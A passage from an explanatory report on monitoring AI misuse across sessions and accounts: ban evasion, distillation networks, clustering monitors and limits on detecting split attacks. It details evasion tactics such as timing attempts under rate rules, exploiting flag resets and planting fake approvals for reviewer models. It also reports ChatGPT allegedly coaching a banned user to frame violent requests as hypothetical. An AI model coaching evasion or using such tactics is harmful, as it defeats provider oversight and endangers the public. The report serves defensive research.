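| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Compression did badly at 20 and 25 copies but better than Magnet at 15. Magnet's results also varied, although in principle copies cannot change its inventory, presumably because the model that marks the capabilities gave different answers on different runs. The test therefore supports the objection only for heavy duplication. Brown and colleagues' buffer is similar, with 30 places instead of 20, and probably has the same weakness. Removing near-identical messages before filling the buffer might help, though an attacker could reword them.

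Magnet is limited in a different way, because it can recognize only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts. If an attacker used an unlisted method, the inventory would stay empty. The experiment covered just two attacks, both in categories on Magnet's list.

It also records nothing when the model refuses, since it reads only what the assistant supplied. Someone who tried 300 times to obtain a dangerous recipe and failed each time would have the same inventory as someone who never asked. Isak and Dressman included failed attacks among their harmless cases, so a detector that flagged a user for trying would have scored worse. That suits a measure of what users have obtained, but a provider that wants to stop retries also needs a count of refused requests, which a buffer of prompts can supply.

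### Storage, time and legitimate specialists

The buffer requires the provider to keep the text of up to 30 requests per user, which are likely to be among the most sensitive things the user has written. Magnet needs only one bit for each listed capability. A provider using Magnet could delete the conversations after marking them, but it could not then check an old entry or search past sessions when experts add a new attack to the list. Human reviewers would also need the text to decide whether a flag was fair. With either system, the provider would probably have to keep some of the conversations.

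Neither paper establishes how long a history has to be. The simulated users in Brown and colleagues' test sent at most 400 requests, and the paper does not model the passage of months or years. One scenario in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* hides four attack fragments among 25 messages in 24 sessions. A 30-message buffer would hold that entire history, so an account with years of use is a much harder case.

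Magnet keeps its records forever, so an attacker cannot wait for old evidence to expire, but an account's inventory can only grow. A web developer could obtain a login form one year, an email template the next and hosting instructions the year after, and end up with the same inventory as someone who assembled a phishing kit in a week. An expiry date would protect the developer but also help a patient attacker. Recording when each capability appeared would let a provider treat the developer differently from the person who took a week, but Magnet's inventory has no dates.

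The harmless users in the two tests also differed. Those in Brown and colleagues' test asked about knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses, so their histories resembled those of biosecurity researchers. Magnet's harmless cases came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. This difference may help explain why Magnet's flags were so much more accurate. Magnet's test therefore doesn't show how often Magnet would flag a professional security tester who has good reason to obtain every part of a phishing kit.

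A monitor that reads requests could consider the tester's explanation, but the espionage group gave Claude the same one. Magnet would disregard the explanation in both cases, which protects against the lie but also penalizes the honest tester. Isak and Dressman suggest keeping intent and capability as separate signals so each organization can decide how to combine them. The explanation would be more useful if the provider could check it, for instance by confirming who employs the user.

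An otherwise ordinary history is weak evidence of innocence. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Both research designs assume that each attacker has a single account, so they would have judged the nine accounts separately and found nothing in eight of them.

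## Users who returned after bans at OpenAI and Anthropic

A provider that finds signs of misuse in an account's history can slow or close the account, but the person behind it may be able to open another. OpenAI has described a banned user who continued with a second account, and Anthropic has described AI companies that used thousands of accounts.

### From a flag to a ban

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given period. It slows an attacker's search but doesn't change how many attempts the search needs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. At ten a day per account, those attempts take a month with one account and a day and a half with twenty.

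An account's violation count rises by one each time a classifier flags the content of a request, and the provider acts when the count reaches a threshold. Elastic, which sells log-search software, published a simple example called *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*. This rule searches the logs of Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses run language models. Each business sets up guardrails to filter topics or kinds of content it wants to block.

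Every ten minutes, the rule searches the past hour for requests that violated a guardrail. It counts the violations for each combination of user, model and cloud account, and raises an alert if any count is above one. An attacker who made one attempt every 61 minutes would never trigger it and could make 300 attempts in about 13 days. One violation on each of two models would also raise no alert, because the rule counts them separately.

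The alert starts an investigation and doesn't ban anyone by itself. Elastic advises the investigator to read the account's prompts and replies from the past day, look for other recent alerts, and check whether somebody has stolen the account or is legitimately testing the guardrails. It recommends disabling or limiting the account in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it in context, including any pattern of behavior over time. A single offense can be enough for a ban. OpenAI may then close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and the person can appeal.

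### How many accounts an attacker needs

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that the classifier flags it with probability f, and that the provider bans an account after k flags. Attempts that neither succeed nor draw a flag change nothing, so they can be left out. Of the attempts that remain, a share f/(f + p) are flags. The attacker loses an account without success if k flags come first, which has probability (f/(f + p))^k. With m accounts, the attacker must collect km flags before a single success in order to fail, so the chance of success is

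1 − (f/(f + p))^(km).

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that no attempt both succeeds and draws a flag, and that the provider can't link the accounts.

With p = 1%, f = 20% and k = 3, an account lasts 15 attempts on average if none succeeds, and the attacker has about a 14% chance of success before the ban. With twenty such accounts, the attacker gets about 300 attempts, and the chance of success goes back up to about 95%. The table shows how much the provider gains by changing one thing at a time.

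| Safeguards | One account | Twenty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1%, f = 20%, ban after 3 flags | 14% | 95% |
| Classifier flags 50% of attempts | 6% | 70% |
| Ban after the first flag | 5% | 62% |
| Model gives way in 0.1% of attempts | 1.5% | 26% |
| Provider links all the accounts and counts their flags together | 14% | 14% |

Linking the accounts helps more against the attacker with twenty accounts than any of the other changes, including making the model ten times more resistant, but it doesn't help against an attacker with only one account.

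Attackers can also improve their odds by learning which wording avoids a flag. If the classifier flags only 2% of attempts instead of 20%, an attacker has about a 70% chance of succeeding with one account.

### The cost to honest users

Stricter thresholds also catch more people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. Someone who sends 3,000 harmless messages will get three false flags on average, and has about a 58% chance of getting at least three. If flags never expire and three lead to a ban, most such users will eventually lose their accounts.

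If the same user spreads the messages evenly over a year and the provider clears the flag count every month, the chance of a ban falls below 3%. But an attacker could exploit the monthly reset by stopping after the second flag each month. With the probabilities above, that attacker would never be banned and would have about a 69% chance of success within a year. The attacker would need to know when a flag has occurred, which is a reason for a provider not to announce every flag.

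The calculation also assumes that false flags fall on users at random, but they probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as security testers. These people would reach the threshold much sooner than the average user.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for all kinds of violations, including use from countries where it doesn't offer its products. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The share of all bans that were mistaken could be much lower than 11%, since people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. But some wrongly banned users may not have appealed, so the number of mistakes could be well above 42,000.

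### The Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what had happened in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered banning it and reporting it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it. O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning." According to Mother Jones (2026), staff had debated whether to alert the police, and company leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so. The company already had a system for recognizing banned users who tried to open new accounts,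 but it did not detect the attacker's second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the police had named the attacker, CP24 (2026) reported.

O'Leary did not explain how the name led to the account. OpenAI may already have had details linking the two accounts but not matched them, or the police investigation may have turned up something new. A name alone would be a poor basis for automatic bans, because many people have the same name.

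In the letter, OpenAI committed itself to several changes:

- It would improve its detection of people who return after a ban, giving priority to the most dangerous.
- It would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag potential violence.
- It would keep refining its criteria for reporting users to the police, which it had already loosened. Under the looser criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.
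- It would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police and direct users in distress to local support.

OpenAI has since said it has improved its detection of repeat violators. Its April description of how it enforces its rules does not include the number of returning users the company catches.

More detail about the second account came out in September, after Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, reviewed large parts of the attacker's chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarizes his findings. The attacker told ChatGPT about the ban on the earlier account. ChatGPT reportedly explained what had triggered the ban and suggested presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical to avoid another flag. ChatGPT still refused some requests, but the attacker got past refusals by repeating or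 slightly rewording the requests, in one case just by adding the word "hypothetically".

If Follman's description is accurate, the attacker had a simple form of the reset advantage. The new account began without the old one's violations, while the attacker knew what had caused the ban. ChatGPT's advice would have lowered f, the chance of a flag, and the formula suggests that lowering f can matter more than having an extra account. The attacker had also told ChatGPT about the ban in plain words, so a monitor that looked for such statements could have sent the new account to a reviewer without matching any names or payment details. The attacker does not appear to have opened accounts to search for a weakness, as someone running a jailbreak campaign would, and the chats Follman described include long violent fantasies as well as requests for information.

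The evidence for this is incomplete. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account, so it is unclear whether they failed only to link the accounts or also to recognize what the second one contained.

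Families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the new complaints accuse officials responsible for public relations of overruling a recommendation to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia's government also sued OpenAI later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

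On November 18, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. According to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the U.S. Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who is required by California law to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. It also wants the court to keep the attacker's messages sealed. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the case. The company has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

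It is hard to know whether a more effective ban, or a report to the police, would have prevented the attack. In April, Mother Jones described many earlier warning signs, including a fire that brought police to the attacker's home in 2023. Police had also confiscated guns from the home and later returned them, though the attacker used different guns in the attack. A threat assessment specialist told the magazine that people often get around account bans on digital platforms and carry on. A Canadian law enforcement source suspected that OpenAI had wanted to limit its own risk, even if the person then turned to another company's chatbot. A ban may also deprive the provider of its best way to monitor someone dangerous.

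Reporting more users also has drawbacks. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have sometimes responded badly to the reports. The magazine also pointed to a gap in what providers can monitor. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans, under which OpenAI reserves the right to monitor accounts for safety but generally leaves the conversations to the customer.

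### The copying of Claude

Anthropic's case involved many more accounts and a different aim, distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

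| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, reworded answers to politically sensitive questions | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
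| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Metadata is the information sent with a request other than its text. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, and in some cases other companies had seen the same groups on their own platforms. No single signal had to be conclusive. Two strangers may share an IP address, but they are unlikely to also share a payment method and send identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

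The accounts were harder to recognize one at a time. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account, which is not unusual for software that uses an API. An example prompt from Anthropic simply asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The prompt looked suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, a pattern that automated comparison of accounts can detect.

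Bans did little to cut off access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access from large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, the service replaced it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. A monitor that judged an account by its overall behavior would therefore have been judging more than one customer. The networks also spread their requests between Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms.

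The companies mostly wanted ordinary answers that Claude was willing to give, so this was not a jailbreak campaign, and neither was the Tumbler Ridge case. The companies broke Anthropic's rules on who could have access and what they could do with the outputs. Copying is also easier to notice than a short series of jailbreak attempts, because the companies needed millions of answers, whereas someone looking for a dangerous recipe may need only one.

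But anyone with access to such a network could use it for jailbreaks. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being flagged and an account is banned after three flags, the formula gives an attacker with 20,000 accounts a 95% chance of at least one success, even if only one attempt in 100,000 works. The real chance would depend on how varied the attempts were and how many accounts Anthropic could link.

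The copying continued after February. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes later findings that Alibaba's campaign alone accounted for 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total. The companies also used stolen credit cards and API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's account. They also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, which required no account.

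Stolen keys are a particular problem for monitoring that relies on account histories, because the thief starts with the victim's clean record and the victim may be the one banned. In a separate hacking case, Anthropic found that criminals had used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data that attackers extract by 90–99%, the largest improvement the company has reported. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before its answer. Unlike a ban, this defense can work on an account that nobody has identified as fraudulent, because it makes each answer less useful for training. But Anthropic can measure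 only the copying it recognizes, so the true reduction may be smaller.

### Sharing indicators between companies

A user banned by one company can go to another that has no record of them. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators of the copying campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and government authorities. In security work, such indicators typically include IP addresses and web domains that an attacker has used. Another company can search its logs for them and may find accounts that looked harmless in isolation. Evidence from other companies also helped Anthropic identify who was behind some of the accounts.

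Anthropic has not reported how many accounts other companies closed as a result. Indicators become less useful once an attacker changes servers or payment cards, and a proxy service that already replaces thousands of accounts can probably replace its servers and cards too. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for the education, security research and startup programs that the networks exploited most.

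Sharing information between companies works best against organizations that reuse equipment. One person with a new email address may leave little to match. To recognize the Tumbler Ridge attacker, another company would probably have needed personal details, such as a name or phone number, about someone OpenAI had decided not to report to the police. If companies routinely exchanged such details, one company's mistake could shut a person out of several services. Companies would therefore need to share successful appeals as well as bans, and Anthropic alone had 42,000 successful appeals in six months.

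## A monitor that compares requests across accounts

A provider that can't tell which accounts belong together can still notice similar requests across them. Someone who uses twenty accounts to retry one harmful request has to send some version of it from each. The versions resemble each other no matter whose name or payment card is on the accounts, so a monitor that compares the text of requests can keep a record of the attempts even when the attacker opens a new account.

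The idea comes from defenses for image classifiers that researchers developed between 2018 and 2022. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) compared each user's new images with that user's earlier ones to catch people searching for a picture that the classifier would mislabel. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) matched images even when the attacker switched accounts.

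Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes an early use of the idea with a language model. The system, also called Clio, uses Claude to summarize conversations, group similar ones and title each group for analysts to browse. In September 2024 Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines with similarly structured prompts. Anthropic removed the accounts because the coordinated pattern broke its rules, although no single conversation did. Clio analyzes conversations after they happen, and at the time Anthropic did not use its results for automatic enforcement.

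To stop an attack in progress, a monitor has to compare requests across accounts while the user waits for a reply. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that does this, designed for attackers who divide a hacking task among many accounts. Some of the researchers had earlier designed the 30-request buffer for individual accounts.

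### From a request to a group

A small language model reads each new request along with the session so far and gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. This part is an ordinary stateless monitor, and a high enough score alone triggers a refusal.

Another model then converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For example, "How do I reset my password?" and "I can't remember my login" should be close together although they share almost no words, and both should be far from a question about baking bread. If the program scales each embedding to a vector of length 1, it can measure the similarity of two texts by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and adding the products. The result, written ⟨a, b⟩, is 1 for identical embeddings and close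 to 0 for unrelated ones.

The next step is clustering, which means sorting items into groups of similar ones. The monitor stores a centroid for each group, roughly the average of its members' embeddings. It compares the new embedding, e, with every centroid, c_j, and picks the closest group:

j* = the j for which ⟨e, c_j⟩ is largest.

If the request's similarity to the closest group is below a threshold, the request starts a new group. Otherwise it joins the closest group, and that group's centroid shifts slightly toward it.

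This example uses embeddings with two entries, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Suppose the centroids of two groups are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity is 0.8 to the first centroid and 0.6 to the second. With a threshold of 0.7, the request joins the first group, and with a threshold of 0.9, it starts a third group.

The monitor keeps a record of the most suspicious requests in each group, leaving out exact copies. It adds up the group's k highest scores and sends the group to a second review if the total passes a threshold and enough of the requests are at least moderately suspicious. Suppose the monitor refuses a single request only if it scores above 0.9, and reviews a group when the five highest scores total more than 2.5. Five requests from five accounts, each with a score of 0.6, would all pass on their own, but together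 they total 3.0. A thousand harmless requests with scores of 0.05 would total only 0.25, because the monitor counts just five of them. The monitor also sends a single request to review if its score is high but not quite high enough for a refusal.

In the review, a language model reads the current request together with the most suspicious earlier ones from the group, each labeled with its session, and then allows or refuses the current one. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and to refuse if the sessions together form a coherent attack. The provider doesn't need to know who owns the accounts.

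### Why the monitor doesn't regroup everything

When requests are grouped one at a time, the groups can depend on the order in which the requests arrive. A provider could avoid this by regrouping all its stored traffic whenever a new request came in, but the program would have to compare every transcript with every other one, so the work would grow with the square of the number of transcripts. With a million transcripts, that is about 500 billion comparisons for each new request.

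Comparing the new request with every stored transcript would take a million comparisons. If the transcripts fall into 10,000 groups, comparing it with each group's centroid takes only 10,000. Brown and colleagues chose the centroid method, and their monitor occasionally merges groups that keep matching the same requests.

The second review is much slower than these comparisons, but few requests need it. In the experiments, the delay for about 99% of requests stayed close to that of the ordinary monitor alone, and the rest took noticeably longer.

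### Finding attacks in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which one model, gpt-oss-120b, supervises several instances of a stronger one, GPT-5.2. The supervisor receives a hacking exercise and sends parts of it to the GPT-5.2 instances, each in a fresh session and disguised as ordinary engineering work. On ten hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and about 37% with this help. A more capable supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% alone and did no better with help, so a monitor on GPT-5.2 would have made no difference to its results.

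The researchers hid attacks on 50 tasks among ordinary sessions of programming agents and web assistants, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the higher ratio, for example, there were 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The researchers repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. A campaign was all the sessions in one attack, and it counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

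| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each session alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each session alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Each session alone | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts helped at both ratios. In the last two rows, it cut the false positive rate by about half without missing more campaigns. But the monitor did worse when there was more harmless traffic. At the lower ratio, it caught up to 87.2% of campaigns with a false positive rate of about 3%. At the higher ratio, catching 85% required a false positive rate of 4.3%. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink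 as harmless traffic grows.

With a false positive rate of 4.3%, the monitor also refuses requests in about 1,170 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. That rate would be too high for automatic bans. A single refused request does less damage than a ban, though it may prevent an agent halfway through a long programming job from finishing.

The ordinary monitor's results vary a lot with the test's setup and scoring. In a separate comparison by the same researchers, it caught only about 20% of the divided attacks at modest false positive rates, but essentially every attack that kept all parts in one session.

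Brown and colleagues also measured time to detection, the number of steps an attacker takes before the monitor refuses a harmful one. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, it was 25.4 steps for the monitor that compares accounts and 37.2 for the ordinary one. They therefore claim that comparing accounts catches attacks about 30% earlier. These figures appear to be 99th percentiles, so they describe the slowest cases. The researchers count a campaign that the monitor never caught at its full length, and at these settings the monitor that compares accounts missed 15% of campaigns, while the ordinary one missed about 32%. The difference in steps may therefore reflect missed campaigns more than how quickly the monitors caught the rest.

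### Two months of attacks by a red team

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and the group each request joined, and they could clear the monitor's record and start again. Real attackers would normally have none of this information and could not clear the record.

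The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Changes in vocabulary could spread the parts of one attack across neighboring groups, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a group's record for too long and cause false alarms. The final version checks several related groups instead of just the closest one. It also removes duplicates and ranks the rest by how suspicious they are before the review.

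Some attackers addressed the reviewing model directly, for instance by putting fake approvals or fake classifier results in their messages. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation.

Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for divided tasks and were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts. People developing a jailbreak kept reusing variants of it, even after switching to a new user ID. A new ID would have reset an account's violation count, but the monitor still placed the new attempts near the old ones, so the reviewing model could read several variants together instead of one isolated request.

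The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand words and then leveled off. This fits the monitor's instructions, which treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence.

The exercise suggests that repeatedly rewording a single trick makes an attacker's attempts easier to recognize as a series. But six people working on a shared set of exercises produce an unusually dense cluster of related requests. One person making thirty attempts among millions of other users would leave much weaker evidence.

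### Repeated jailbreak searches

Automated searches leave more evidence because they make many attempts. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking triggered many flags before it beat strong classifiers. UK AISI concluded that providers need to monitor batches of requests as well as single interactions.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested this in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026). The team included Xander Davies, who had helped develop that search. They built their own, simpler version of Brown and colleagues' monitor. Once a group contains five different requests, a second model reviews it, regardless of how suspicious the individual requests looked. If the model judges the group harmful, the monitor refuses every later request that falls into it. Otherwise, the model reviews the group again as it grows.

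The attacker looked for text that would get a harmful request past the defense when added before the request. The attacker learned only whether the defense had blocked each attempt, and the defense had no information about accounts. The table shows the share of 35 harmful requests that each method eventually got past the defense. In the second method, PAIR, a language model rewrites the added text after each block. The third uses only PAIR's opening proposals, without revising them.

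| Method | Attempts allowed per harmful request | Success, requests judged alone | Success, groups judged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Opening proposals only | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

The monitor works against these searches partly because it limits the number of useful attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the monitor blocks the group after five, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding, and opening more accounts doesn't raise that chance. Blocking the group also stops the attacker from learning. Boundary Point Jailbreaking relies on seeing which small changes to its text get through, and the attacker can't see that when every attempt fails.

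The last row of the table suggests that much of the monitor's effect comes from limiting the number of attempts. Without groups, unrevised proposals reached a 60% success rate, three quarters of PAIR's, with half as many attempts. This agrees with Bayoumi and colleagues' finding on extra attempts.

Sabolić and colleagues mostly chose requests that needed a long search, which favored the defender by giving the monitor more attempts to group. On ten easier requests, however, Boundary Point Jailbreaking still failed every time within 30,000 attempts. The runs that measured success contained no harmless traffic, so the attacks were not hidden among other users' requests, as they were in Brown and colleagues' experiments. An attempt also counted as successful if the defense let it through, whether or not a model would have given a harmful answer.

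The result for PAIR depends on how carefully each side tunes its system. PAIR reached about 26% with better settings and 49% with ten times as many attempts. After the researchers improved the instructions for the classifier that judges single requests, the tuned PAIR failed on all 15 harmful requests in that test.

Sabolić and colleagues adapted attacks specifically to this kind of defense, and these regained high success rates, in some cases 100%. The monitor is a strong obstacle to existing attack tools, but a provider should not rely on it alone against experts who know how it works.

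### Honest users in a blocked group

In the same study, the defense blocked 0.35% of harmless requests when it judged each request alone and 3.5% when it also judged groups of requests. On a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, that would mean 35,000 refusals instead of 3,500. Sabolić and colleagues had removed borderline requests from the harmless traffic, so they expect a real service to block a larger share.

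The refusals would also be uneven across users. When the monitor blocks a group, it refuses every later request that falls in that group, including requests that would have passed on their own, so someone who works on a blocked topic could be refused repeatedly while most users never are. A banned user has a decision to appeal, but a user refused because of what strangers asked may never find out why.

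Li and colleagues point out that honest users rarely send image classifiers sets of nearly identical pictures. Chatbot users, however, often ask the same things. Students on one course may all paste in the same assignment, and thousands of programmers may ask about the same error message after a software update. Similarity alone is therefore poor evidence of an attack, so the monitors for language models need a second model to judge what a group of similar requests is about.

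That second model matters most for topics that ordinary classifiers already score as slightly suspicious. Anthropic used Clio to check its own classifiers for mistakes and found that they sometimes flagged job seekers' questions about their resumes, programming questions about security or web scraping, and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons. In Brown and colleagues' monitor, many such requests would fall into the same groups, where their moderate scores would add up and trigger reviews. The reviewing model's instructions include a rule against refusing a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions, and a warning that the policy used in the test "can over-block legitimate defensive cybersecurity work."

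A provider can reduce the harm in several ways, each with a drawback. Brown and colleagues' version decides whether to allow the current request, so a legitimate request can still pass even if its group looks suspicious. But each decision requires another call to the second model, which gives an attacker another chance to manipulate it. Blocking the whole group requires fewer calls and gives the attacker less information. A block that expired after a few days would spare later users, but it would have the same weakness as account records that expire. The provider could also have a person review the accounts in a suspicious group, as Anthropic did with Clio, but the attack might succeed before the review.

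The similarity threshold also involves a trade-off. Sabolić and colleagues found that a low threshold put more harmless requests into large groups that the second model judged harmful, while a high one split the attack into many small groups and let it succeed more often. Waiting for a group to grow larger before reviewing it greatly reduced the number of reviews but left the false positive rate about the same.

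Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate honest users from attackers by changing the embeddings themselves. Their system, TwinGate, makes two embeddings of each request. The first comes from a model trained to place the parts of a harmful task close together, even if they look unrelated, and to keep harmless requests away from them. The second comes from an ordinary model that recognizes near-repeats. If a request closely matches an earlier one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its first embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

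TwinGate blocked at least one part of about 76% of the harmful tasks that were not in its training data, while blocking less than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a related test, the first block came on average at the attacker's second or third request. An existing monitor that reads a window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless requests in the same comparison.

The rule about near-repeats should keep popular harmless questions from looking like a coordinated attack. But if TwinGate wrongly blocks a question once, everyone who asks it later will get the same refusal. The main test could not measure how often this happens because repeated requests had been removed from the data.

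TwinGate also needs a lot of fast memory. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about 6 million requests, and at 7 million the slowest 1% of requests took more than 840 milliseconds. The test ran at 1,000 requests a second, which would bring in 6 million requests in 100 minutes. TwinGate therefore merges similar old entries. Detection held up well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, even when the parts of an attack were spaced as far apart as possible, but it fell sharply with room for a tenth.

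The harmless requests in such a test matter as much as the attacks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included harmless users who wanted the same pieces of functionality as the attackers. With tight limits on wrongly blocked requests, neither TwinGate nor a monitor modeled on the one from Brown and colleagues stopped any of the attacks.

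## A proof about attackers whose accounts cannot be linked

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun et al., August 2026) also proves how well any monitor can do when honest users want the same pieces of code as an attacker. The proof covers attackers who split a task across accounts that the provider cannot connect.

### Three requests with two possible explanations

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a phishing kit. One asks for a login page, another for code that sends email and the third for instructions on hosting a website. One person may have opened all three accounts and be assembling the kit on a laptop. Or the accounts may belong to a web developer, a shop owner and a student who have never met. The provider's record can be identical in both cases, down to the wording, the times and the connection details. The cases differ only in what happens to the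 answers afterwards, which the provider can't see.

A monitor decides from the record, which is the same in both cases, so it has to treat them alike. If it refuses C, it stops the attacker in one case but turns away the student in the other. If it refuses C half the time, it does so in both cases. A more capable model reading the requests would not help either. Sun and colleagues prove that classifier scores, embeddings, summaries and even draft answers cannot separate the cases, because the provider computes them all from that same record.

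Many real attackers leave clues, such as a shared payment card or requests at regular intervals. The proof assumes the monitor can use every such clue, so its pessimistic results apply to attackers who leave none.

### The best possible monitor

Sun and colleagues define an ideal defender to find the limit on what any monitor can do. The defender has the complete history of requests, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of which accounts the provider's own rules can connect and which piece of functionality each answer would supply. It doesn't know what people will ask in the future or who will combine the answers. No real monitor working from the same record can do better, because the ideal defender could run the same program.

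The paper uses two rates to measure how often a monitor refuses honest users. Matched denial is the share refused among harmless requests that ask for something an attack also needs, like the student's question about hosting. Background denial is the share refused among all other harmless requests. A single overall rate could look low even if the monitor refused many matched requests. In one test, matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so a monitor that refused a quarter of them and nothing else would have an overall false positive rate of about 0.016%.

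Suppose the attacker sends each request once, from a new account, and the harmless requests look just as new. An attack that needs A, B and C fails if any one of them is missing, so the monitor should refuse the part that the fewest honest users want. If 10 honest users want A, 20 want B and 30 want C, refusing A to everyone stops the attack and turns away 10 of the 60 honest users, or 16.7%. A provider that finds this too costly can have the monitor refuse A only some of the time, at random. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can then guarantee is

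1 − x/D,

or zero if x is larger than D. Here x is the average number of matched requests the monitor refuses, and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack, which is 10 in the example. If the provider limits matched denial to 1% of the 60 requests, x is 0.6 and the attacker still succeeds 94% of the time.

### Familiar users, new users and retries

A monitor can do much better if it can recognize honest users. Suppose the businesses that need email code use the same accounts for years, while the attacker always uses a new one. The monitor can then refuse a chosen part to new accounts and allow it to familiar ones. In Sun and colleagues' data, this rule stopped every attack that made one attempt per part and refused only about 0.8% of matched requests.

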